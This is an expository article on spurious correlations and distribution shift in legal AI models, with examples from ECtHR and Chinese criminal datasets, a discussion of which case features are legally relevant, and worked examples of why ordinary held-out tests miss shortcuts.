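# Spurious correlations in legal AI: why models fail on new kinds of cases, and how to test for it

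## Legal prediction tasks and the kinds of distribution shift

Legal prediction models learn from past legal documents to forecast how a court will decide a case or to sort legal texts by subject. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) trained such models on Ukrainian court decisions from before the war with Russia and tested them on decisions issued after the full-scale invasion. Their predictions were much worse on the later decisions, because martial law had changed court procedure and the training data did not reflect the change.

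Distribution shift is computer scientists' term for this mismatch between a model's training cases and the cases people use it on. Some of the resulting errors come from real changes in the law or the caseload. Others can arise because the model has learned to rely on a feature, such as paragraph numbering or a stock phrase, that correlated with the outcome in the training documents but has no legal bearing on it.

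### Outcome prediction and topic classification

Outcome prediction, which much of the literature calls legal judgment prediction, means predicting a court's decision from a text about the case. The input is usually a statement of facts, and the label (the answer the model should give) is some part of the court's decision.

Most of this work uses two datasets. The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) hears allegations that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, and the usual ECtHR dataset pairs the factual paragraphs of about 11,000 cases with the Convention articles that the court found violated, if any. CAIL2018 (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) contains 2,676,075 criminal cases, taken from judgments on a public Chinese court website. A model has to predict the relevant law articles, the charge and the prison term from the description of the facts. That description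 comes from the judgment, so it is the court's account of events, not the file that the lawyers had before trial.

The second task is topic classification, in which a model assigns subjects to a legal text. EUR-LEX contains 65,000 European Union laws, which the EU's Publications Office has tagged with concepts from the EuroVoc thesaurus. UK-LEX contains 36,500 United Kingdom laws sorted into 18 broad or 69 narrower topics, such as health care or finance. LEDGAR contains clauses from contracts that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, each labelled with its main subject. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) combines the ECtHR cases, EUR-LEX and 80,000 of the LEDGAR clauses into one benchmark, a shared set of tests for comparing models.

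The two tasks differ in how much of the answer the text contains. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, point out that sorting requests by area of law generally has a clear right answer, which a lawyer can check from the same text. A court's decision may depend on circumstances that the available documents leave out, or on how a particular judge responds to the arguments. The text given to an outcome model may therefore not determine the result, but training still rewards the model for using anything in the text that happens to correlate with the result.

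Case selection can also create distribution shift. For CAIL2018, Xiao and colleagues kept only cases with a single defendant and removed charges and law articles that occurred fewer than 30 times. A robbery with three co-defendants is therefore out of distribution for a model trained on CAIL2018, even if it came from the same court in the same month as the training cases.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

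Most of the older results concern fine-tuned classifiers. Developers start with a language model that has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text, typically by filling in hidden words. BERT, a widely used model of this kind, has about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Legal-BERT is a version trained on legislation, court cases and contracts. The developers then add a final layer with one output per label and continue training on labelled documents. The resulting classifier takes in a case and returns a score for each article or topic, and it can't do any other task.

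How a classifier handles long judgments partly determines what it can learn from them. BERT accepts at most 512 word fragments, but many judgments run to thousands of words. For ECtHR cases, Chalkidis and colleagues encoded each paragraph separately and combined the results, while Ovcharov cut the Ukrainian texts off at the limit.

A prompted model is a large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, that receives the case and an instruction, with no further training for the task. *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (2023) describes how to convert LexGLUE documents into prompts, using a template for each dataset that introduces the text, the question and the permitted answers. One prompt in *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) explains what it means for the US Supreme Court to overrule its own precedent, supplies the opinion, offers "yes" and "no" as options, and tells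 the model to work step by step before it answers.

The same study compared the two approaches on 260 tasks of classifying US court opinions. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters reached 87% accuracy, and the best commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 78% when prompted. The commercial models date from early 2025 and have had several successors, so the size of the gap is out of date. The difference in method still matters for studying distribution shift, because researchers can search a classifier's labelled training cases for features that correlate with the answer, but they usually can't do this for a commercial language model, since developers seldom publish the training data. That data may also include the test cases. In a programming example from Kapoor and colleagues, GPT-4 solved most problems from one competition website that predated the end of its training data and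 failed on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorised solutions.

Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also alter a prompted model's output considerably, so a test result applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

### Where courts use such models

All the corpora above are research benchmarks, and a high score on one is no evidence that any court relies on the model. Courts and public authorities do use related tools, and the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) keeps a register of them. Its *1st Report on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the judiciary* (2025) counted 125 tools, mostly from Europe. That total includes anything meant to make courts more efficient or accessible, so it is weak evidence of how widely prediction tools are used.

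Some entries match the two tasks. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ ΚΑΤΑΓΕΓΡΑΜΜΕΝΕΣ ΑΠΟ ΤΟ ΚΕΝΤΡΟ ΠΟΡΩΝ ΚΥΒΕΡΝΟΔΙΚΑΙΟΣΥΝΗΣ* (2026), a copy of the register, lists Prometea as functional. The public prosecutor's office of Buenos Aires developed it with a university to predict the outcomes of cases and to pick out urgent ones from large volumes of files. The register also lists OLGA as functional. This assistant at a German higher regional court classifies applications by their facts; the court had more than 13,000 diesel cases pending in October 2022. Courts in Buenos Aires also use a prompted model, ChatGPT, to classify employment cases, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*.

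A register of this kind records what a tool is for and whether it is running. Finding out how often the tool errs, and on which cases, requires testing it.

### How researchers split the data

To test a model, researchers divide their labelled cases into three sets. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set (or development set) to make choices during development, such as when to stop training. They hold back the test set until the end, then use the model's score on it to estimate how well the model will perform on new cases.

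How well a test set represents real use depends on how researchers divide the cases. A random split assigns cases by chance, so all the parts cover the same years and have much the same mix of subjects. Xiao and colleagues split CAIL2018 this way, with 1,710,856 cases for training and 965,219 for testing. A chronological split uses the earliest cases for training and the latest for testing. In LexGLUE, the ECtHR cases run from 2001 to 2016 for training, from 2016 to 2017 for validation and from 2017 to 2019 for testing. The chronological split is closer to real use, where the cases are always later than those the model was trained on. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022), in *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, repeat an earlier argument that random splits artificially remove changes that occur over time.

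The organisers of the competition built on CAIL2018 did both. They selected 217,016 documents for a first round of testing, waited until the participants had confirmed their final models, and then collected 35,922 newly appearing documents for a second round (*Overview of CAIL2018*, 2018).

Secondary accounts of these splits can be unreliable. Ovcharov writes that LexGLUE uses random splits, but Chalkidis and colleagues document a chronological split for every dataset in it except CaseHOLD, a set of undated questions about US rulings. Missing dates are a common obstacle to chronological splits. *NitiBench+* (2026) examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that 10 give a full date for every item and another 15 give partial dates.

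### Accuracy, micro-F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the others, as is normal in legal data. Suppose a test set has 100 cases, of which 90 ended in a violation and 10 did not. A model that answers "violation" every time is 90% accurate, although it has learned nothing about the cases.

The F1 score shows this because it is calculated for each class and both kinds of error lower it. The formula is F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of cases correctly assigned to a class, FP is the number wrongly assigned to it, and FN is the number that belong to it but were missed.

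| Class | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation (90 cases) | 90 | 10 | 0 | 180/190 = 0.95 |
| No violation (10 cases) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0/10 = 0 |

Macro-F1 averages the classes equally, which gives about 0.47 here. Micro-F1 adds up the counts over all classes before applying the formula, which gives 180/(180 + 10 + 10) = 0.90. When every case has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, so it has the same weakness. The two differ when a document can have several labels, as in EUR-LEX. Many studies report both F1 scores because micro-F1 mainly reflects how the model does on common labels, while macro-F1 shows whether it handles the rare ones at all.

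The baseline results for CAIL2018 show the same effect on real cases. The ten most common charges account for 79% of the cases and the ten rarest for 0.12%. A neural network predicted the charge with 97.6% accuracy, but its macro-recall (the share of cases correctly identified for each charge, averaged across charges) was only 21.4%. A simpler classifier based on word counts had lower accuracy (94.0%) but higher macro-recall (56.2%). Choosing between them by accuracy would have favored the neural network, even though it missed most of the rare charges.

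Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues dealt with class imbalance by changing the data instead of the score. They removed cases from the largest class of each task until it was no bigger than all the others combined, so a model that always gave the same answer could not exceed 50% accuracy.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of shift using three quantities defined from the text of a case, X, and its label, Y. P(X) is the distribution of texts, or how common each sort of case is. P(Y) is the distribution of labels, which are outcomes or topics. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the text.

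In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed. The surge of diesel cases at the German court is a plausible example. If a classifier was trained before the surge, its training data would have included few such claims, even if the law that applied to them had not changed.

In label shift, P(Y) changes. The topics of legislation change with political events, and Chalkidis and Søgaard found that label proportions in the training and test sets of EUR-LEX and UK-LEX differed five to nine times as much under a chronological split as under a random one. Label proportions can also vary by place. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was trained on 1.5 million cases from across the country. Kapoor and colleagues, relying on a journalist's investigation, report that the rate of violent reoffending in Cook County, Illinois,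 was a tenth of the rate in that national data. Risk estimates calibrated to the national rate would be far too high there.

In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same text has a different correct answer. If a legislature raises the value above which theft counts as a serious offence, identical thefts can lead to different charges before and after the reform. *LawShift*, a benchmark by Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), is built around such revisions and distinguishes 31 types, including changes to whom or what an article of law covers, to its conditions and to the length of the sentence it sets.

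Whether an amendment produces concept shift depends on what the text includes. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the version of a statute that governs a case generally depends on when the relevant events occurred, with exceptions, such as when a newer provision better protects a party's rights. If the text gives the date of the theft, a single rule can apply the old threshold up to a certain day and the new one afterwards, so P(Y|X) has not changed. A model trained only on older cases will still get the new ones wrong, because it had no examples of the new threshold. If the text omits the date, the model cannot determine which threshold applies, however much training data it has.

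The three kinds of shift rarely occur alone, and the first often causes the second. Suppose a court hears equal numbers of two types of claim, and 80% of one type succeed but only 20% of the other. Half of all claims then succeed. If the second type grows to 90% of the caseload, the overall success rate falls to 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%, even though the court treats each claim exactly as before. A fall in the success rate therefore does not by itself show that the law or the judges have changed.

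The literature uses the terms loosely. Chalkidis and Søgaard use "temporal concept drift" for changing label proportions, which are label shift in the sense above, and Ovcharov uses it for everything that changed in Ukrainian decisions over the years. A change in how a court's registry numbers its paragraphs would be a trivial covariate shift. It would not affect anyone's rights, and it should not change a model's predictions unless the model had come to depend on the numbering.

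## When a predictive feature is legally irrelevant

A spurious feature is a property of the input, such as paragraph numbering, that correlates with the label in the data but has no legal bearing on the decision. A feature has legal bearing if the applicable law makes the decision depend on it, or if it is evidence of something the decision depends on. For example, a robbery statute may not mention knives, but the word "knife" in the facts is evidence that the robber was armed, which may affect the charge.

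This definition refers only to the data and the law, so a dataset can contain a spurious feature that a particular model doesn't use. If a model learns a decision rule that relies on the feature, that rule is a shortcut.

Other fields use "spurious" differently. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, surveyed 200 papers and found that machine learning researchers rarely address causation directly. They call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is harmful, or is one a human would not use. A correlation can be spurious by one definition and still be useful for prediction. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide both follow the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a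 model could predict tides fairly well from moonlight.

The legal definition is a version of the relevance criterion. Bell and Wang object that judgments of relevance usually reflect what a developer had in mind rather than anything in the data. This objection is weaker in law, because statutes and precedents, not the developer, set out what a decision depends on. It still applies to some extent where lawyers disagree about what is relevant.

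*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines this requirement mathematically. Let Z be the property that should not matter, such as the paragraph numbering, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. If f is invariant to the numbering, renumbering the paragraphs never changes the predicted outcome. The definition works for any Z, so someone with legal knowledge still has to decide which properties should not matter.

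### Three sources of correlation

A spurious feature can correlate with the outcome because the two have a common cause. In an early classifier of ECtHR cases on the right to life, the phrase "the Chechen Republic" counted towards predicting a violation. The armed conflict there is a plausible common cause, since it led to killings by state forces and put the region's name into the statements of facts. But the name is not a ground for finding a violation, and a model that relies on it is likely to wrongly predict one in a Chechen case where the state respected the Convention.

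The correlation can also come from reverse causation, in which the outcome shapes the text. Court staff draft the facts section of an ECtHR judgment during the proceedings and finalise it only after the court has decided, as T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*. They add that a court may highlight the authorities' failures when it finds a violation, and their efforts to comply when it does not. Both kinds of fact can be legally relevant. The problem is the emphasis, which partly results from the decision and would be missing from an account written before the hearing.

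Finally, the selection of cases can create a correlation that is absent from the full caseload. Suppose a court decides 200 cases, 100 with a long statement of facts and 100 with a short one. Half of each group end in a violation, so length does not predict the outcome. The court's database omits 40 of the 50 cases with short statements and no violation, but includes all the others. In the database, 50 of the 60 cases with short statements (83%) are violations, compared with 50 of the 100 with long ones. A model trained on it would learn that a short statement of facts indicates a violation. Real databases have similar gaps. T.Y.S.S and colleagues note that single judges dispose of most inadmissible applications to the ECtHR, and that the public database omits those decisions.

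Correlations can also arise by chance, especially for rare words in small datasets. These tend to disappear as researchers add cases. Correlations from the other sources last until courts change how they write their documents or researchers change how they collect them.

The source of the correlation also affects how to check a model against ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues prove that if the text influences the label, and Z is linked to the label only through a common cause, an invariant model's predictions must be statistically independent of Z (f(X) ⊥ Z). For example, if Z records whether a document uses the old or new format, the model should predict violations equally often for both formats. If the label influences the text, the predictions must be independent of Z only among cases with the same outcome (f(X) ⊥ Z | Y). This condition also applies when selection alone links Z to the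 label.

Training a model to meet the wrong condition can make it discard useful information. Even a model that meets the right condition may not be invariant to Z, because the conditions describe averages over many cases, and the effects of Z on its output in individual cases could cancel out. ECtHR judgments are also hard to fit into either scheme, since the facts influence the decision and the decision influences how the registry describes the facts.

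### Discrimination, instability and lack of skill

Fairness researchers call these two conditions demographic parity and equalized odds when Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex. Spurious reliance and unlawful discrimination overlap. For example, a model that predicts a conviction from the defendant's race uses a feature that is both irrelevant and forbidden. Paragraph numbering is also irrelevant, but it is not a protected attribute.

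Features that the law permits can also have discriminatory effects. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a widely used tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which found twice as many false positives for Black defendants as for white ones. This disparity is serious, but it is not enough to identify the inputs that caused it. A permitted input, such as a criminal record, could cause it if it were more common in one group. Discrimination law would then determine whether the result is unlawful, and removing spurious features might not change the answer.

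Random instability is a separate problem from reliance on a spurious feature. A prompted model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and it is also sensitive to the prompt, including the order of any worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence that changing this order can shift performance by double-digit percentage points. When a model relies on a spurious feature, adding that feature makes one answer more likely across many cases. To distinguish the two problems, researchers can run each unchanged case several times and compare that variation with the effect of adding the feature.

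A model can also be wrong because it lacks skill. If it has never learned that applicants must meet a deadline, it will accept late applications whatever format they are in. A shortcut, by contrast, causes errors mainly in cases where the spurious feature points to the wrong answer, so a model that relies on one may do very well on other cases. Having no shortcuts does not make a model useful, since a model that guesses at random has none.

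### Judges, states, length, gender and criminal records

Some features are harder to classify than paragraph numbers, because the law lets courts consider them for certain purposes or because courts respond to them when they should not. For each feature, it helps to ask whether the law lets courts consider it, whether it influences them in practice, and whether its link to the outcome would hold elsewhere.

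The law does not permit a decision to depend on the judge's surname. An early experiment, now mostly of historical interest, tested whether a simple classifier could predict ECtHR outcomes from the surnames of the judges on each bench alone. It used judgments published by September 2017 and a pool of 185 judges. The classifier's average accuracy was 65%, compared with 75% for models given the text and 50% for guessing.

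The result is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the judges influence the decision to a large extent. The judge from the accused state always sits on the Chamber or Grand Chamber that hears the case, so the judges' names partly reveal which state was accused. They also reveal roughly when the court heard the case. The classifier learned from the outcomes of whole benches, not from individual votes. Lech Garlicki, the Polish judge, sat in 44 of the Article 13 cases in the data, and 38 of them ended without a violation, but this doesn't show how he voted.

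More recent work offers better evidence that individual judges matter. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, predicted French appeal courts' decisions on where children should live. Models trained on a single judge's past rulings consistently outperformed a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many cases. The best of them reached an F1 score of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the general model, but the typical gap was smaller. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that small formulas capture most decisions of the magistrate judges it examined, but that in some cases judges treat similar defendants very differently. A judge's name may therefore help predict the outcome and still be spurious in the legal sense. It would not help predict decisions in another court, and at the ECtHR it stops being useful when the judge's nine-year term ends.

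It is harder to say whether the respondent state is legally irrelevant. All parties to the Convention have the same obligations, and T.Y.S.S and colleagues treat the state's identity as a distraction because judges should not decide a case based on which government is defending it. But they also mention fact patterns typical of particular states, such as prison overcrowding. Overcrowding is legally relevant, and the state's name may act as a proxy for it. A model that relies on the name would continue to predict violations after the state had built better prisons. T.Y.S.S and colleagues also refer to a large literature on the court's inconsistent approach to its decisions. Some governments may therefore receive more lenient treatment, but the inconsistency doesn't establish that they do.

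The length of the facts has no legal weight either, and there is little reason to think it sways the judges. Instead, the outcome seems to affect the length, since the court usually needs fewer facts to dismiss an inadmissible application. The correlation depends on the registry's drafting habits, so it probably wouldn't hold for a summary written by the applicant's lawyer.

Courts generally may not base a criminal decision on a defendant's gender, except under provisions that specifically concern it, such as rules on pregnant defendants. Gender may still influence their decisions. If judges in some court had given women shorter sentences than men for the same conduct, gender would help predict that court's sentences, and an accurate model would reproduce the unequal treatment. Any such effect could vary in size between courts and periods. Deleting explicit mentions of gender may not remove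 its influence on a model, because the model can infer gender from other details. Researchers can measure this influence by changing only the defendant's gender in a case and comparing the model's predictions.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the label being predicted. In many legal systems, for example, a criminal record can lawfully increase the sentence, but it does not establish that the defendant committed the new offence. In a dataset like CAIL2018, where models predict both the charge and the prison term, a mention of an earlier theft could therefore be relevant to the term but largely irrelevant to the charge. An exception is that some offences include a previous conviction in their definition. Judges who know the record may also let it influence their view of the evidence, and it would then predict findings of guilt for reasons the law does not accept. How well any of these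 correlations transfers to another jurisdiction depends on that jurisdiction's rules on sentencing and evidence.

### Forecasting a court and applying the law

The usual argument against models with shortcuts goes as follows:

1. A court's decision should follow from the legally relevant facts.
2. The model's predictions depend on other features.
3. The model is therefore defective.

The second premise is empirical. *Knowledge is Power* (2022), for instance, reported that a leading model of the time based its predictions on irrelevant information. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is about courts and the conclusion is about a model. The argument also needs the premise that a model of court decisions should rely on the same grounds as the court.

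Someone who only wants a forecast can reject that premise. A company deciding whether to settle wants to know how likely it is to lose. If one judge rules for employees more often than another on similar facts, leaving out the judge makes the forecast less accurate, even if the judge's tendency is improper. On this view, a spurious feature can be useful for predicting an outcome even though it isn't a legal reason for it.

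The objection holds only if the link between the feature and the outcome is stable. Kapoor and colleagues argue that prediction works where the dynamics are known and stable, as in the physical sciences, and that this is rarely true of people and societies. A forecasting model that relies on judges' names can become less reliable when judges retire and new ones are appointed, and one that relies on drafting habits can fail when a registry changes its template. Users may not notice until the forecasts have been wrong for some time.

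The objection also applies only to models that actually forecast decisions. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, of which only 12 did so. Many of the others used the text of the final judgment. To forecast a decision, a model needs documents from before it was made. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues) describes a system that predicts ECtHR judgments from communicated cases, which the court publishes early in the proceedings, often years before it decides.

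To advise a client, a lawyer needs to know which changes to the case would affect the decision. A spurious correlation is misleading about this even if it forecasts outcomes well. Long statements of facts may correlate with violations in the training data, for example, but that does not mean padding an application will improve its chances. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, warns in its review of JURI SAYS that relying on such predictions may encourage lawyers to base their strategy on factors other than the legal merits.

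The argument against using the forecast is strongest when the user is the judge. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, conclude that a predictor can help a judge in an individual case only if it gives legal justifications, and that only those justifications should matter. Part of their reasoning appears in a related paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* Suppose a model is right in 80% of the cases where it predicts a violation. Treating 80% as the probability of a violation in the current case assumes that the prediction is the only relevant fact about that case. A judge who has read the file may know other relevant facts, such as that the applicant missed the deadline.

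A court system that cared only about its total number of errors might still accept a predictor that was accurate enough. It would then have to tell some litigants that they lost because statistically similar cases usually lose, which is not a legal reason. Kapoor and colleagues would allow such tools to alert lawyers to common mistakes in their briefs, as suggestions they can ignore, but not to make decisions or final recommendations to a decision-maker.

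### How far experts agree on relevance

This assumes that lawyers can tell which facts are relevant. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu et al., 2023) tested that assumption with two specialists in human rights law and 40 ECtHR cases. For each article the applicant invoked, the experts predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the words in the facts that supported their prediction. This produced 76 case-article pairs.

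The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.24 across the 76 pairs and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. Only 13 pairs exceeded 0.4, the usual threshold for "moderate" agreement. Some of the disagreement arose because one expert highlighted more text than the other, an average of 485 words per pair compared with 373.

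Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the researchers set the task. Agreement was significantly lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial. That article has many parts, and the experts did not know which one the applicant had relied on. Agreement was also lower for secondary allegations that the court's database omits, and it tended to fall as the number of paragraphs rose. More precise instructions might raise agreement, but other causes would remain, such as the abstract wording of the Convention, which can support more than one line of reasoning. The study used only two experts, so it can't show how much lawyers in general would disagree.

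Agreement between the models and the experts was even lower than agreement between the two experts. Kappa averaged about 0.12 with one expert and just under 0.10 with the other, using an attribution method that scores how much each word contributed to a prediction. Giving the models the text of the relevant article raised micro-F1 from about 66% to 74% but hardly changed their agreement with the experts.

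These results make a single expert's highlighting a doubtful standard for judging a model. If a model ignores a passage that one lawyer marked, another lawyer might have ignored it too. T.Y.S.S and colleagues had one expert sort predictive words into spurious and genuine, and they acknowledge that a second expert might have sorted some of them differently. But lawyers who disagree about which events in a prison matter most can still agree that the paragraph numbers do not matter. A test for shortcuts is most convincing when it uses a feature that lawyers agree is irrelevant. If it uses a contested fact, it needs the opinions of several experts.

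## Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

A model that relies on a spurious feature can score very well on held-out cases, because a random split leaves the feature as useful in the test set as it was in training. *Knowledge is Power* explains the problem with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The diagram has four variables:

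- C is the legally relevant content of the case, such as the fact that Bob robbed Alice of her car.
- N is the irrelevant content, such as Bob's race, the grammar and the drafter's writing habits.
- T is the text that the model receives.
- Y is the judgment.

Arrows run from the relevant content (C) to both the judgment (Y) and the text (T), and from the irrelevant content (N) to the text. No arrow runs from N to Y, because under the rule of law irrelevant content must not affect the judgment. A model should therefore learn P(Y|C), the probability of each judgment given the relevant content. But nobody has a reliable way to separate C from the rest of the text, so developers train models to learn P(Y|T) instead. The text reflects both C and N, so the model can use either to predict the judgment.

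Non-causal features (N) can help predict the outcome (Y) because they are often correlated with the features that cause it (C). In one of the study's examples, more men than women caused serious damage in a dataset's robbery cases. The damage justifies the heavier sentences, but a model could learn to predict them from the defendant's gender.

Looking at the text can also create a correlation between N and C. For example, a statement of facts can be long because the events were complicated or because the drafter was wordy. Among long statements, a terse style then suggests complicated events, even if drafters are assigned to cases at random. If complicated cases more often end in a finding of a violation, style helps predict the outcome.

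The diagram describes how courts ought to decide. Where judges respond to irrelevant facts, it would need an arrow from N to Y, and where a registry finalises the facts after the decision, it would need one from Y to T. Either arrow would give a model more ways to learn a shortcut.

### Rules that fit the data equally well

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss on the training cases:

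L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(tᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of cases, f(tᵢ) is the model's output for text i, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output gets further from the label. The formula depends only on the outputs, so two rules that give the same output for every training text have the same loss, whatever features they use.

Suppose every violation in a dataset involves unlawful detention without a court order, and the registry has put the same stock phrase in each of those judgments. No other case has either feature. A model could predict a violation when it finds the unlawful detention, the phrase, both, or at least one of them. All four rules make no errors on this dataset. They would disagree about a lawful detention described with the phrase, but the dataset contains no such case, so a random split can't put one in the test set.

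*Knowledge is Power* lists 25 decision rules that a model could learn from the paper's diagram and finds that 11 of them can reduce the loss to zero. Only one of the 11 relies on the relevant content alone. These counts depend on how the researchers enumerated the rules, so they don't estimate how often real models learn a wrong rule.

Which rule a model learns depends partly on how easy each one is to learn. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns even when a more complex one predicts equally well. A stock phrase is probably easier to learn than the fact that an investigation was inadequate, because the phrase is the same few words every time, while a judgment can describe an inadequate investigation in many ways. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*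 (2020) identifies two kinds of imbalance in training data, one geometric and one statistical, that each lead models trained in the standard way to rely on a spurious feature, even in easy tasks. The failure disappeared when neither imbalance was present, although the proofs cover only linear models on such tasks.

Cross-validation, which repeats the random split many times, doesn't solve the problem because each test set comes from the same pool. A chronological split helps only if the link between the feature and the outcome changed during the period.

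### A worked example

Perfect overlap between a phrase and a legal ground is unusual, but a model can prefer the phrase without it. Suppose half the cases in a dataset are violations. A legal signal, such as whether the authorities failed to investigate a death, agrees with the outcome in 80% of cases. A stock phrase agrees with it in 95%, which means that it appears in 95% of the violations and is absent from 95% of the other cases. Among cases with the same outcome, the two are independent. In 1,000 cases, the expected numbers are:

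| | Phrase agrees with outcome | Phrase disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Legal signal agrees with outcome | 760 | 40 |
| Legal signal disagrees | 190 | 10 |

The phrase and the legal signal point to different outcomes in 230 cases, and the phrase is right in 190 of them. A model therefore achieves the highest accuracy by following the phrase whenever the two conflict.

The same result follows from the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a violation divided by the probability of no violation. A signal that agrees with the outcome with probability p has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). This gives ln 4 = 1.39 for the legal signal and ln 19 = 2.94 for the phrase. Let l and s be +1 when the legal signal and the phrase, respectively, point to a violation, and −1 when they point the other way. Because violations make up half the cases, the formula needs no constant:

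log-odds of a violation = 1.39l + 2.94s

The model predicts a violation when the total is positive. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the phrase always determines the sign of the total, and the legal signal only changes the model's confidence.

Suppose a developer uses the model in two other courts, where the legal signal is as reliable as before. In the first, the phrase appears equally often in both kinds of case. In the second, the phrase agrees with the outcome only a fifth of the time.

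| Rule | Held-out cases | Court where the phrase is uninformative | Court where it usually misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best combined rule | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| Legal signal alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |

*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives an example of a reversed correlation like the one in the last column. Gender and hair colour were paired in the opposite way in the test images than in the training images, and the model's predictions reversed as well.

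A developer who chose between the two rules by their held-out scores would pick the combined rule, which is worse in both new courts. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the same pattern in real data. They retrained the final layer of ten existing networks for different lengths of time on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for tumour detection. In nearly all cases, the versions with higher accuracy on data like the training set had lower accuracy on the new data, so selecting models by held-out accuracy would have missed the ones that did best on new data. Four of five other datasets showed the same pattern to some extent.

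More training data from the same source doesn't stop a model from relying on a shortcut. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model can minimise the loss over an entire population and be nearly perfect there, but fail on a different population. Overfitting to the quirks of a small sample therefore doesn't explain the failure. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates the same failure with simulated data in which a spurious feature's correlation with the outcome reverses between training and testing. The mean squared error was about 18 times as high on the test data, and the ratio did not shrink as the training set grew.

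A real case may contain many more legal signals than the worked example. Two independent signals that are each 80% reliable have a combined weight of 2.77, slightly less than the phrase's weight, but three have a combined weight of 4.16. A model with three such signals would follow them when they all agreed, and the phrase would determine its prediction only when they conflicted. Its accuracy in a new court would fall by less than in the example, which would make the shortcut harder to notice.

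### Other reasons for a drop in accuracy

One remedy is to test the model on cases from another court or period, but a shortcut is only one possible explanation for a fall in accuracy there. Two models could each lose 15 percentage points in a new court for different reasons. The first takes a shortcut by relying on the phrase, which now agrees with the outcome in 80% of cases instead of 95%. The second relies only on the legal signal, whose reliability has fallen from 80% to 65% because the new cases are more finely balanced.

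Changes in the law, such as a higher threshold for serious theft, can have the same effect. New vocabulary can cause errors too, for instance if a reform renames an offence and the model doesn't recognise the new term. Neither kind of error shows that the model relied on irrelevant content.

Research outside law supports the explanation that the new cases are harder. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored images by how easily a model could confuse them with other classes. The new datasets contained more of these confusing images, which accounted for much of the lost accuracy. This explanation can overlap with the one from spurious correlations, though, because the paper attributes some of the confusion to them, such as when a model associates a sea background with ships.

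*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on detecting fake speech, suggests a way to distinguish a shortcut from a general change in the data. A general change lowers the performance of almost any model, whereas a shortcut causes selective failures. In the court where the phrase usually misleads, the combined rule is right whenever the phrase agrees with the outcome and wrong in every other case. Harder cases would probably cause errors in both groups.

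Comparing several models may therefore help, but a drop that they all share doesn't rule out a shortcut, because classifiers trained on the same ECtHR judgments could all have learned the same one. Differences between models aren't conclusive either. Teney and colleagues cite an experiment in which BERT models that differed only in their random starting points performed similarly on a standard language test but very differently on a second one, HANS, so the standard test didn't show which of them would do well on HANS.

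### Shifted test sets that keep the cue

A model that relies on a shortcut can also keep its accuracy on new cases. If another court uses the same template, the phrase will still agree with the outcome in 95% of that court's cases, and the combined rule will still score 95%. The combined rule will do worse than the legal signal alone only if the phrase becomes less reliable than that signal, which in this example means below 80%.

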